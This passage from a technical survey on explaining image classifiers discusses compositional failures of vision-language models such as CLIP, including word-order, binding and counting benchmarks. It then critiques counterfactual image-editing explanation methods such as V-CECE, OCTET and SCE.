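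Retrieval scores do not help find these errors. Dimitriou and colleagues also generated graphs for 300 video frames from the Action Genome collection. For 17% of the frames, their network's first choice was the nearest frame in another class, which they consider comparable to their earlier results. But the reference distances came from the same generated graphs. If a generator left out every helmet, the reference would leave them out too, and the omission would not lower the network's score.

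## Vision-language models that confuse who does what to whom

Even a perfect scene graph describes only the image, so its relations belong in an explanation of a model's decision only if the model uses them. Some models give nearly the same output for a dog chasing a child and a child chasing a dog. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in models that match images to captions, where swapping two words in a caption is enough for a first test.

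### How CLIP matches images and captions

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. The score of an image and a caption is the cosine similarity of their vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the class whose caption scores highest. This makes CLIP an image classifier, so one could use the explanation methods from the earlier sections on it.

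During training, the program scores all N × N pairings of a batch of N images and their N captions, then adjusts both networks so that each true pair scores higher than the other pairs in its row and column. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that this does little to teach CLIP word order. A caption about a horse eating grass is compared with captions about kitchens and buses, and almost never with one about grass eating a horse. A model can therefore do well by treating a text or an image as a "bag of words", an unordered collection of concepts much like a label set.

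To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in COCO's captions. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images with normal captions and 34.1% with shuffled ones. When they instead cut each image into nine pieces and rearranged them, CLIP succeeded for 28.4%. BLIP, a later model, fell from 81.4% to 69.0% with shuffled words and 59.4% with rearranged images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, but CLIP lost about a third of its successes in the first test and almost half in the second. Still, guessing among thousands of captions would almost never succeed, so most of the score does not require order. Cutting up an image also damages the objects in it, which may explain part of the larger loss.

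### Captions with the same words

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". If s(C, I) is a model's score for caption C and image I, the model passes the text test when it prefers the right caption for both images:

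s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).

It passes the image test when it prefers the right image for both captions:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).

The group score is the share of examples that pass both tests. An example passes both only if its two correct pairs score higher than its two incorrect ones, which happens in one in six random orderings.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
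|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL, the best model by group score | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

Scores below chance are consistent with a model that treats captions almost as bags of words. If word order barely affects its scores and one photograph matches the shared words slightly better, the model picks that photograph for both captions and fails the example. A model that ignored word order completely would score both captions equally and pass no examples. A model that ignored the images would also pass none, because it would prefer the same caption for both photographs.

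CLIP's text score also depends on what is swapped. It was 22.8% for the 233 examples that swap relations, 34.8% for the 141 that swap objects, and 80.8% for the other 26. Many of those 26 are pairs such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", in which the words change meaning, so the two captions name different concepts.

Models can get *Winoground* examples wrong for reasons other than failing to use structure. The dataset is small and varied, and *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

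Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a much larger and more uniform test, the Attribution, Relation and Order benchmark. It includes 23,937 cases about relations and 28,748 about attributes, all taken from *Visual Genome*. Each case has an image, cropped to the two objects concerned, and two captions, one true and one false, so guessing is right half the time. In a relation case, the captions might describe a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse. In an attribute case, the false caption swaps the adjectives, so that a crouched cat and an open door might become an open cat and a crouched door.

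CLIP chose correctly in 63% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases. BLIP reached 88% on attributes but averaged 66% for spatial relations and 56% for verbs, and it gave a caption in which the grass eats the horse a probability of 81%. Flava scored 73% on attributes and 25% on relations. A model that ignored word order would score about 50%, so Flava must have distinguished the relation captions to score 25%. It may have preferred certain word orders regardless of the image, and the test cannot rule this out because it uses only one image per case.

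### Wrong captions that the text gives away

A reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing a photograph. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested how well a program can do by judging the text alone. They used two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that rates its grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks from the Attribution, Relation and Order benchmark and two similar collections, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

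CLIP did little better than guessing even though the wrong captions contained clues that would have made the task easier, so this objection does not explain its low early scores. The objection casts more doubt on later claims of improvement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, adding captions with swapped words as wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, but it might have done so by learning to recognise odd sentences.

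Hsieh and colleagues built a corrected benchmark. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, and then removed by hand those that happened to be true of the image. They then calculated how much more plausible and grammatical each true caption was than its false counterpart, and discarded examples until the false captions came out ahead by any given margin as often as the true ones did. On the remaining 7,512 examples, the text-only models score 49% to 50%.

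The wrong captions in the corrected benchmark include replacements, which introduce a new concept, and swaps, which only rearrange the concepts in the correct caption.

| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 94.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 79.2% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 65.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
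| Objects swapped | 60.2% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Attributes swapped | 62.3% | 74.9% | 100% |

CLIP is nearly as good as people when the label set contains a different object, but much worse when the label set stays the same. In the third row, replacing "sitting" with "standing" changes the words, so even a bag of words could detect it, but CLIP often fails there too. Some of its trouble with relations therefore seems to lie in recognising them, not only in assigning the roles.

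NegCLIP's gain shrank on the corrected examples. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with a CLIP model trained further on the same photographs without swapped captions. On swaps generated the old way, NegCLIP scored 94.4% and the other model 68.8%. On the corrected swaps, the scores were 75.3% and 70.8%, so most of NegCLIP's apparent progress had come from detecting bad sentences.

### Binding that CLIP stores but hardly uses

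A failure to match captions could mean either that the image vector lacks the needed information or that the comparison between the image and caption vectors doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using CLEVR scenes with two objects.

They first repeated the usual test. For a scene with an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP has to choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, a collection of computer-drawn animals with different attributes.

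They then examined each kind of vector separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that receive only the finished vector. The probe for cubes, for example, learns to predict the cube's colour, and they test it on combinations of objects and colours missing from its training data. On CLEVR, the probes were right for 96% of the images and 100% of the texts.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these results with random guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. That baseline is too low for a question about binding, because a label set with "red" and "blue" already narrows the choice to two colours. A program that knew only the label set would be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new networks only to report which colours were present, and probes on these networks' vectors reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. Both figures are above 50%,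 probably because such training does not remove all traces of binding. The gap between 66% and 96% is still good evidence that CLIP's image vectors contain binding, but the gap for texts is weaker evidence than it first appears.

A search task supports the result for images. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contain one red sphere, which adds no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time, even with 35 objects in view, while matching the same vectors to captions performed at chance. Clutter did reduce the accuracy of the colour probes for images, from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

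If both vectors contain the binding, a small correction to the comparison might be enough to use it. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied the text vector by a matrix A, so the score became

⟨f_image(x), A f_text(t)⟩,

where x is the image, t is the caption and the brackets stand for the inner product. They trained only A, using captions with swapped words as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

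Accuracy improved less on photographs. On the swaps in *SugarCrepe*, the matrix raised accuracy from 62% to 74% when the researchers trained it on COCO, and to 68% when they used captions from the web. Some of the gain with COCO may be unrelated to binding, because *SugarCrepe* uses COCO photographs. Hsieh and colleagues had already raised a similar CLIP model from 63% to 71% on swaps by training it further on COCO without any swapped captions.

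An explanation of a model's decision must distinguish the information the model stores from the information it uses. CLIP's original choice between captions hardly depended on binding, so an explanation of that choice that mentions which object was red would be unfaithful. A classifier trained on the same image vectors could depend heavily on binding. Inspecting the encoder alone cannot show which kind of explanation is right, because that depends on how the vector is used afterwards.

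The same caution applies to work on other image networks. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can often tell from a network's internal vectors whether two patches of an image belong to the same object, but it does not establish that this information affects performance on any task. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal fades as the distance between the patches grows. The signal is also less reliable at separating two objects of the same class, such as two men on bikes, and explanations need binding most in these scenes.

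### Binding and counting in newer models

The best models now score much higher than those of 2022. Generative vision-language models receive an image as many patches and write text about it, so they do not have to compress the whole image into one vector before comparing it with a caption. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a *Winoground* group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, compared with 14.5% for the best model in the original study. With a different scoring rule, GPT-4.1 scored 91.38%, above the 85.5% for people.

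That last comparison is not quite fair. Under the new rule, the correct pairing of both images with both captions only has to get a higher total score than the swapped pairing, so guessing succeeds half the time instead of one time in six. The crowd workers also saw one image and one caption at a time, so they could not compare pairings. Even so, 69.75% under the original rule is far above what a bag of words could achieve. GPT-4.1 is no longer a recent model, and current ones may well do better.

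*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes binding errors, in which a model reports the right objects but assigns an attribute or role to the wrong one, from reports of objects that are not there. It compares binding errors to illusory conjunctions in human vision, in which a person briefly shown a red circle and a blue square reports a blue circle and a red square. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* describes a study in which models made fewer binding errors on a grid of shapes when they received each cell as a separate image. This suggests that the models could recognise the features but mixed them up when several objects were in view.

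*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls attribute binding a persistent bottleneck and argues that it is inherently harder than modelling relations. BLIP's 2022 scores suggest the opposite, with 88% on attributes and a much lower score on relations. Which is harder probably depends on the model and the test.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports evidence that when generative models bind features correctly, they use an object's place in the image as an index, which the paper calls a position ID. This involves two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between patches and words. When a model has to name the colour of a sphere, one group computes the sphere's position ID, and the other uses it to retrieve the colour stored there. If the first group returned the position of a neighbouring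 cube, the model would report the cube's colour instead. Position may not be the only index, since *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) lists positional binding as one of three mechanisms that earlier work found in transformers, the type of network behind these models.

Models differ even more in counting than they seem to in binding. *SITUATE* (2026) reports that in 2025, the best model in a comparison that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 60% of the time when it counted up to 20 objects of mixed shapes. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested newer models on pictures of dots. All of them counted up to four dots almost perfectly. The largest number of dots that a model counted exactly about 80% of the time was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

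Counting objects in photographs is harder. On a collection with 8 to 80 objects per image, the models gave the exact number for 11% to 52% of the images. Given these results, most current models should distinguish one rider from four in the street scenes discussed earlier, but we would need strong evidence to accept an explanation in which a model relied on there being 40 riders instead of 35.

A model's own description of a scene is not reliable evidence of what it counted. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked GPT-6.1 to list every shape in 50 crowded drawings and state how many there were of each kind. The model's list was exactly right for 20 drawings, but in 19 of those the numbers it stated did not match the list. A user who treated one of those 19 lists as an explanation of the numbers would have an accurate description of the drawing that did not account for the model's answer.

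### A classifier made of small patches

Some image classifiers cannot use the overall arrangement of a scene, whatever they learn. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a network, BagNet, by modifying a ResNet-50. It examines an image of 224 × 224 pixels through small overlapping patches. For each patch p it computes the evidence e_c(p) for every class c, without access to the rest of the image, and then takes the average over all P patches:

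score_c = (1/P) Σ_p e_c(p).

BagNet averages the evidence from image patches, so it responds to how often a feature occurs but not to where it is. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal bicycle would, since it does not check for a frame between them.

BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet's test photographs when it used patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and for 80.5% when it used patches of 17 × 17 pixels. The second figure is about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012. High accuracy on photographs full of relations is therefore not evidence that a classifier uses those relations. Arrangement may still matter for other tasks, because ImageNet's classes are mostly kinds of object, which can often be recognized from local details.

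Ordinary networks share this behaviour to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, roughly preserving local textures but destroying overall shapes. People find such images very difficult, but the accuracy of VGG-16, one of the classifiers in the bird experiments, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart also had little joint effect on VGG-16's output. This joint effect was larger in deeper and more accurate networks, so the VGG-16 result does not carry over directly to the ResNet50 that the Athens group explained.

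BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, mainly from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. It recognised grooms from patches showing where a suit meets a neck. A patch can therefore contain a very local relation, such as part of a suit being worn, but not one between distant objects.

### When the label set is more faithful

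Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cyclist "safe" whenever a helmet is visible anywhere in it. The starting photograph shows a man riding a bike without a helmet, and the nearest "safe" photograph shows him wearing one. Comparing the label sets of the two photographs gives the edit "add helmet". Comparing their scene graphs gives that edit and a second one, which adds a "wearing" edge between the man and the helmet.

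The explanations lead to different predictions for a third photograph, in which a helmet hangs on the handlebars. A reader of the graph edits would expect "unsafe", because nobody is wearing the helmet. A reader of the label edit would expect "safe", which is what this classifier outputs. The graph better describes how the first two scenes differ, but the label set better explains the decision.

Let L(x) be the label set of image x, and suppose that the classifier has the form f(x) = g(L(x)). Then a change that leaves the label set the same cannot change the class. Any edit path between images of different classes must therefore add or remove a concept. Relation edits in the path describe real differences between the scenes, but those differences don't affect the class. They also add to the edit distance, so the program may pass over a photograph that differs in one object and choose one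 with more similar relations but more changed objects.

Few real classifiers have exactly this form. A model that ignores relations may also ignore the named concepts and respond to texture or brightness, in which case the label set is unfaithful too. BagNet's response to fingers on a green background is an intermediate case. A label set could include "hand", which is close to what the network detected, whereas the triple (person, holding, fish) suggests that it recognised an action across the whole scene.

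### Swapping the structure and keeping the labels

Whether a model uses binding or roles can be tested by changing only those. The test needs several versions of the same scene:

| Version | Label set | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, white van | | the starting point |
| White car, red van | same | whether binding affects the output |
| Red car, white van, in each other's places | same | how much an irrelevant change affects the output |
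| Blue car, white van | different | whether the model responds to these colours at all |

For each version x′, the effect is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over many scenes, where f is the model's score for the class being explained. If swapping the colours has a clearly larger effect than moving the vehicles, the model's output depends on something that the label set leaves out. If those two effects are about equal and introducing the new colour has a large effect, the label set is probably enough to explain this decision. If none of the changes matters, the class score does not depend on the colours, and the test provides no evidence about binding.

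To reverse the roles, the 
dog and the child swap places while both keep running in the same direction, so that the child now chases the dog. Half of the scenes should run from left to right and half from right to left, because otherwise a model could pass by checking which of the two is on the left. Koishigarina and colleagues found a similar problem in PUG:SPAR, a collection in which certain attributes always appeared on the same side, and made PUG:SPARE to remove it.

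Size can mislead in the same way. If a red car and a larger van swap colours, more of the picture becomes red, and a model that only measures the amount of red would respond to the swap. The two objects should therefore cover similar areas, or the van should be larger in half of the scenes and the car in the rest.

A change in the output can be informative even when the output is wrong. If a classifier labels a child chasing a dog "dangerous" and a dog chasing a child "safe", its labels are reversed, but they do depend on who is chasing whom. The test should therefore measure the change in the output as well as the accuracy. It should also change the image as well as the caption, because a language model can score one caption higher regardless of the image, and this can look like an understanding of the picture.

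The result applies only to the decision tested, since a detector built on the same network may use structure that a place classifier does not. None of the Athens group's retrieval experiments included a swap test, so the "riding" and "on" edges in their explanations may or may not have affected the classifiers' decisions.

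## Edited images: testing whether a proposed change flips the decision

A swap test changes an image and runs the classifier again. Retrieval methods skip that step. In an example from Dervakos and colleagues, a classifier labels one photograph "wild animal" and another "domestic animal", and the only difference between their annotations is that Forest is replaced with Bedroom. A user would read this as "if this animal were in a bedroom, the classifier would call it domestic", but the researchers admit that they cannot put the animal in a bedroom to check.

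For a starting image a and a retrieved image c, retrieval guarantees that

- c has the target class;
- the edits turn the description of a into the description of c.

Neither fact determines the class of a*, the edited version of image a, unless the classifier's output depends only on the description. In the example, both descriptions contain only the word "Animal". If the forest photograph shows a wolf and the bedroom photograph a cat, the classifier may have responded to the animal, in which case it would still classify a wolf in a bedroom as "wild".

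Dervakos and colleagues suggest that a user could look for photographs of wild animals in bedrooms and classify them. They also planned to use generative models to make the edits. An image made this way, called a generated counterfactual, is artificial but keeps most of the starting photograph, whereas a retrieved photograph may differ from the starting one in many ways that the description omits.

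### Applying concept edits one at a time

V-CECE, by Spanos and colleagues from the same Athens group, carries out this plan. It compares images by their concepts, using WordNet to weight each possible edit, and finds the nearest image in another class. It then computes the set of insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two that has the lowest total weight. It makes these edits to the starting image one at a time and runs the classifier after each, stopping when the class changes or no edits remain.

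Spanos and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the edits:

- Local: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model, looks at the current image and picks the most sensible of the remaining edits.
- Global: the program ranks edits by how often they occur in the explanations for all images of the starting class, and applies the highest-ranked ones that fit the image.
- Local-global: the program uses only the edits proposed for this image but sorts them by the global ranking.

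For each edit, two detection programs outline the object, and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, repaints the outlined area, a process called inpainting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also specifies what should appear behind a deleted object and where a new one should go. Spanos and colleagues did not train the diffusion model on their photographs, because it could have learned statistical biases from them and made the edits look more successful than they were.

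The paper describes the edits as the provably smallest set that is guaranteed to change the class if the program applies all of them. The proof doesn't fully support this claim, because applying every edit to the starting image doesn't produce the retrieved image. The matching algorithm only finds the lowest total cost of turning one set of concepts into another, and it is the retrieved image that has the target class. With a DenseNet classifier, the class still had not changed for 11% of the images in the local order and 15% in the local-global order. In the local order, the edits may not follow the computed pairs of concepts, since the prompt lets Claude replace any object on the "remove" list with any on the "add" list.

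Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the edits may be enough by themselves, so they stop at the first change of class. But stopping there doesn't find the smallest sufficient group. If the class changes after the fifth edit, that edit may have been enough alone, or it may have needed one of the earlier four. Five edits have 31 non-empty subsets, so testing them all would be feasible for a single image.

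Even so, V-CECE's results suggest that retrieved explanations contain many unnecessary edits. On *Visual Genome* photographs with a ResNet18 classifier, the group's earlier set-based and graph methods each listed about 12 concept edits on average, whereas V-CECE changed the class after about 2.5.

### Stop or move

In the main experiment, models classified driving scenes from BDD100K, a collection of photographs taken from cars, as "stop" or "move". The models were three convolutional networks (DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet), a transformer (Swin) and three Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, one of which was tested with and without its "thinking" mode.

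Spanos and colleagues also showed 31 people a sample of the edited sequences, all starting from "stop". The participants marked the step at which they thought the label should change, and said whether the image had severe visual faults. The ranges in the table cover the three orders.

| Classifier | Edits | Class changed | Edits in the survey sample | Edits according to people | Images without severe faults |
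|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 4.8–5.4 | 85–89% | 5.22 | 2.21 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.9–5.9 | 81–95% | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 3.8–4.1 | 88–98% | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30% |
| Swin | 4.7–5.4 | 83–94% | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.1–3.2 | 95–96% | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4–3.1 | 97–98% | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0–3.5 | 99–100% | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80% |
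| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3.8–4.4 | 96–98% | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70% |

In one scene, the first edit removed the car blocking the road, and people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both changed their answer to "move" after it. DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building and added a halo. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models understand the scenes at a human level and that the other networks do not.

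The survey exaggerates this gap. Each sequence ended when the classifier changed its answer, so people could choose the same step or an earlier one, but not a later one. Anyone who thought the scene needed more edits could only answer that the label had not changed. Choosing one of the displayed steps at random would give an average of 3.1 for DenseNet. People's average was lower, at 2.21, so they tended to choose early steps, but some of the difference from the classifier's average of 5.22 comes from the survey's design.

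The wording of the prompt also gave the Claude models an advantage. It asked whether the car had to move or stop "based on its surroundings" and instructed them to focus on what defines each class. The survey participants answered much the same question, whereas the other networks had learned the classes from labelled photographs. The two groups also overlap, since EfficientNet needed about as many edits as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

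The paper's text misreports one result. It states that 59.7% of DenseNet's counterfactual images were visually incorrect, but the results table and appendix show that about 60% were correct. The other 40% are still a serious problem, because a classifier may have reacted to a fault in the image rather than to the missing car.

### What "remove car" leaves out

V-CECE's edits concern only the presence of concepts, and Spanos and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not consider relations between concepts. Like any plain label set, the edits also leave out binding and counts, so "remove car" can mean removing one car or several.

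The image can therefore contain more structure than the explanation. In the driving scenes, people usually changed their answer when the car directly ahead disappeared. Removing a car parked at the roadside would have counted as the same edit, "remove car", but wouldn't have cleared the way. The editor has to choose which car to remove, and this choice matters because of the car's position relative to the driver, which the label set leaves out. For insertions, Claude chooses which object to put the new one in front of, and the list of edits doesn't include that choice either.

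### Moving and recolouring separate objects

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides some of this structure. It explains a DenseNet that takes an image of a driving scene and classifies whether the car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Its generator, BlobGAN, represents a scene as up to 40 blobs, most of which correspond to an object or a part of the road. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and angle, and a separate "style" vector for its appearance.

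The program first looks for blobs that reproduce the original photograph. It then searches for a new set of blobs z that minimises

L(M(G(z)), y) + λ Σₖ ( ‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁ ).

Here G turns blobs into an image, M is the driving model, and L measures how far its output is from the target decision y. φₖ and ψₖ describe the position and style of blob k, and the superscript 0 marks their starting values. ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, which favours leaving most values unchanged. A larger λ keeps the new scene closer to the original.

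OCTET is a white-box method. It follows gradients through the driving model to find out how each blob should change, and uses the model's internal features when reproducing the photograph.

Because each blob has its own style, the program can change one car's brake lights without changing the other cars. It can also add or remove objects and alter distances. Its edits can therefore show binding, counts and spatial relations, but the resulting picture doesn't label them. A relation such as "wearing" would appear only as a position.

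In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the model did not choose "stop". It chose "stop" when the program moved that car closer and made its lights clearer. It also chose "stop" when another vehicle's brake lights were turned on, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected. The model may have responded to the total amount of brake light, regardless of which car it came from. If so, a graph that assigned the lights to the right car would include a distinction that the model ignored.

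Zemni and colleagues also ran a user study in which people predicted a model's decisions, which was missing for the bird classifiers. They planted a fault in a model that makes decisions about turning right, so that cars on the left of the road also affected its decisions. Twenty people saw photographs with the model's decisions and OCTET's counterfactuals, and another 20 saw only the photographs and decisions. Both groups then predicted the model's decisions on new photographs.

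| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned "left" when describing the model | 65% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is statistically significant (p = 0.0028), which is good evidence that the pictures conveyed something about the model itself. The study had no group that saw retrieved photographs or lists of concepts, so it does not show that generated images explain a model better than those do.

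### Changes that nobody asked for

A generated image may differ from the original in more than the intended edit. Spanos and colleagues describe a diffusion model that adds a blob resembling a bus. If the predicted class changes, the classifier may have recognised a bus or merely reacted to different pixels.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* that unintended changes can spread across an image. To change a classifier's answer from jay to bulbul, an earlier method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, any of which could have changed the class.

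Their remedy is to fix in advance the region that may change. If R is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the new image x and the original x⁰ must satisfy

(1 − R) ∘ x = (1 − R) ∘ x⁰,

where ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Limiting the changes to the bird's head in one image and its body in another gives two separate explanations. Sobieski and colleagues write that a user can then be certain which part the new prediction is based on. That holds for the region, but the head's colour, shape and texture may all have changed together. The heat map over the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans had the same limitation.

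Other methods restrict the changes in different ways. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) copies regions from a retrieved photograph into the original image until the predicted class changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) combines a mask with changes to named concepts. It builds the classifier into the image generator, so the method does not directly explain a separate, existing classifier.

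Masking the edit may not keep the rest of the image unchanged, because many diffusion models compress and decode the whole image. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this leaves slight traces even outside the edited region. When they pasted the original pixels back there, the accuracy of two commercial detectors of generated images fell from over 90% to about 55%. A classifier of driving scenes may be much less sensitive to these traces than detectors that look for them. But pasting the pixels back is easy and removes one possible cause of a changed decision.

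For the forest example, a few additional images would help separate the bedroom from the editing:

| Version of the photograph | What a change to "domestic" would suggest |
|---|---|
| The editor processes it without changing the scene | traces of processing are enough |
| The editor replaces the forest with a different forest | repainting the background is enough |
| The editor replaces the forest with a bedroom | the bedroom matters, if the other two versions stay "wild" |

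OCTET includes something close to the control in the top row. Before the program changes any blobs, its reproduction of the photograph should get the same decision as the original. Spanos and colleagues report no comparable control for V-CECE, so it is unclear whether DenseNet needed more edits because it uses other concepts or because visual faults gradually built up.

### Testing the flip on a copy of the model

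*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to realistic images and small changes. It adapts three older criteria for explanations. Fidelity requires a plausible change that the model responds to strongly and robustly. Understandability requires few changes, in terms a person can interpret. Sufficiency requires enough different counterfactuals to reveal several causes.

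To test fidelity, they train a new network to imitate the original, starting from different random weights. They then count how many of the counterfactuals that changed the original's decision also change the copy's. A change that works only because of a peculiarity in the original's weights, as an adversarial example often does, will probably fail on the copy.

Bender and colleagues compared their method, SCE, with three others. One test used faces, where a planted copyright tag was correlated with smiling. Another used tissue samples, where the malignant samples came from one hospital and the benign ones from another.

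| Method | Faces: decision changed | Faces: change held in the copy | Tissue: decision changed | Tissue: change held in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 29.2% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 93.0% | 44.6% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 100.0% |

DiME's edits flipped the decision for most of the faces, but only about one in eight of the successful edits also flipped the copy's decision. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a feature the model generally relies on.

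Testing changes on a copy of the model somewhat favours SCE, which uses a smoothed copy in its own search. A change that fails on the copy may also reveal a real quirk of the original, which a faithful explanation should include. If both networks react to the same traces of editing, the change will pass. The test therefore cannot replace the unedited or repainted controls.

Bender and colleagues also tested whether the counterfactuals helped repair a model. A simulated user with perfect knowledge labelled the counterfactuals, and the researchers retrained the model on them. For the faces with the copyright tag, retraining with counterfactuals from SCE removed 69.6% of the errors on test images without the planted correlation, compared with 3.0% for DiME. Real users would probably do less well, since 35% of the people who saw the counterfactuals in OCTET's study did not mention the planted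 fault.

### Editing a relation

Testing an edge in a scene graph requires an editor that can change the relation and keep the objects. *VENUS* (2026) describes an image editor meant to do this. A user changes a photograph's graph by selecting objects, editing attributes or altering relations, and the program tries to change the image to match while preserving the rest. *SimGraph* also edits images from graphs, but first turns the triples into a caption. If two objects have relations in both directions, it keeps only one of the relations. The caption could also cause the role confusion described in the previous section, so someone has to check that the edited image shows the requested relation.

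These tools were made for editing images, not explaining classifiers, but they could be combined with the paired changes in *CAGE-SGG*. That method chooses each intervention by the type of relation, because erasing the area where two objects touch is a better test of "wearing" than of "behind". If a classifier labels a cyclist "safe", one edit could move the helmet from his head to the handlebars. One control could repaint the helmet on his head, and another could move a similar-sized bag from his back to the handlebars. If only moving the helmet changes the class, and this happens with many riders facing in different directions, then "wearing" belongs in the explanation.
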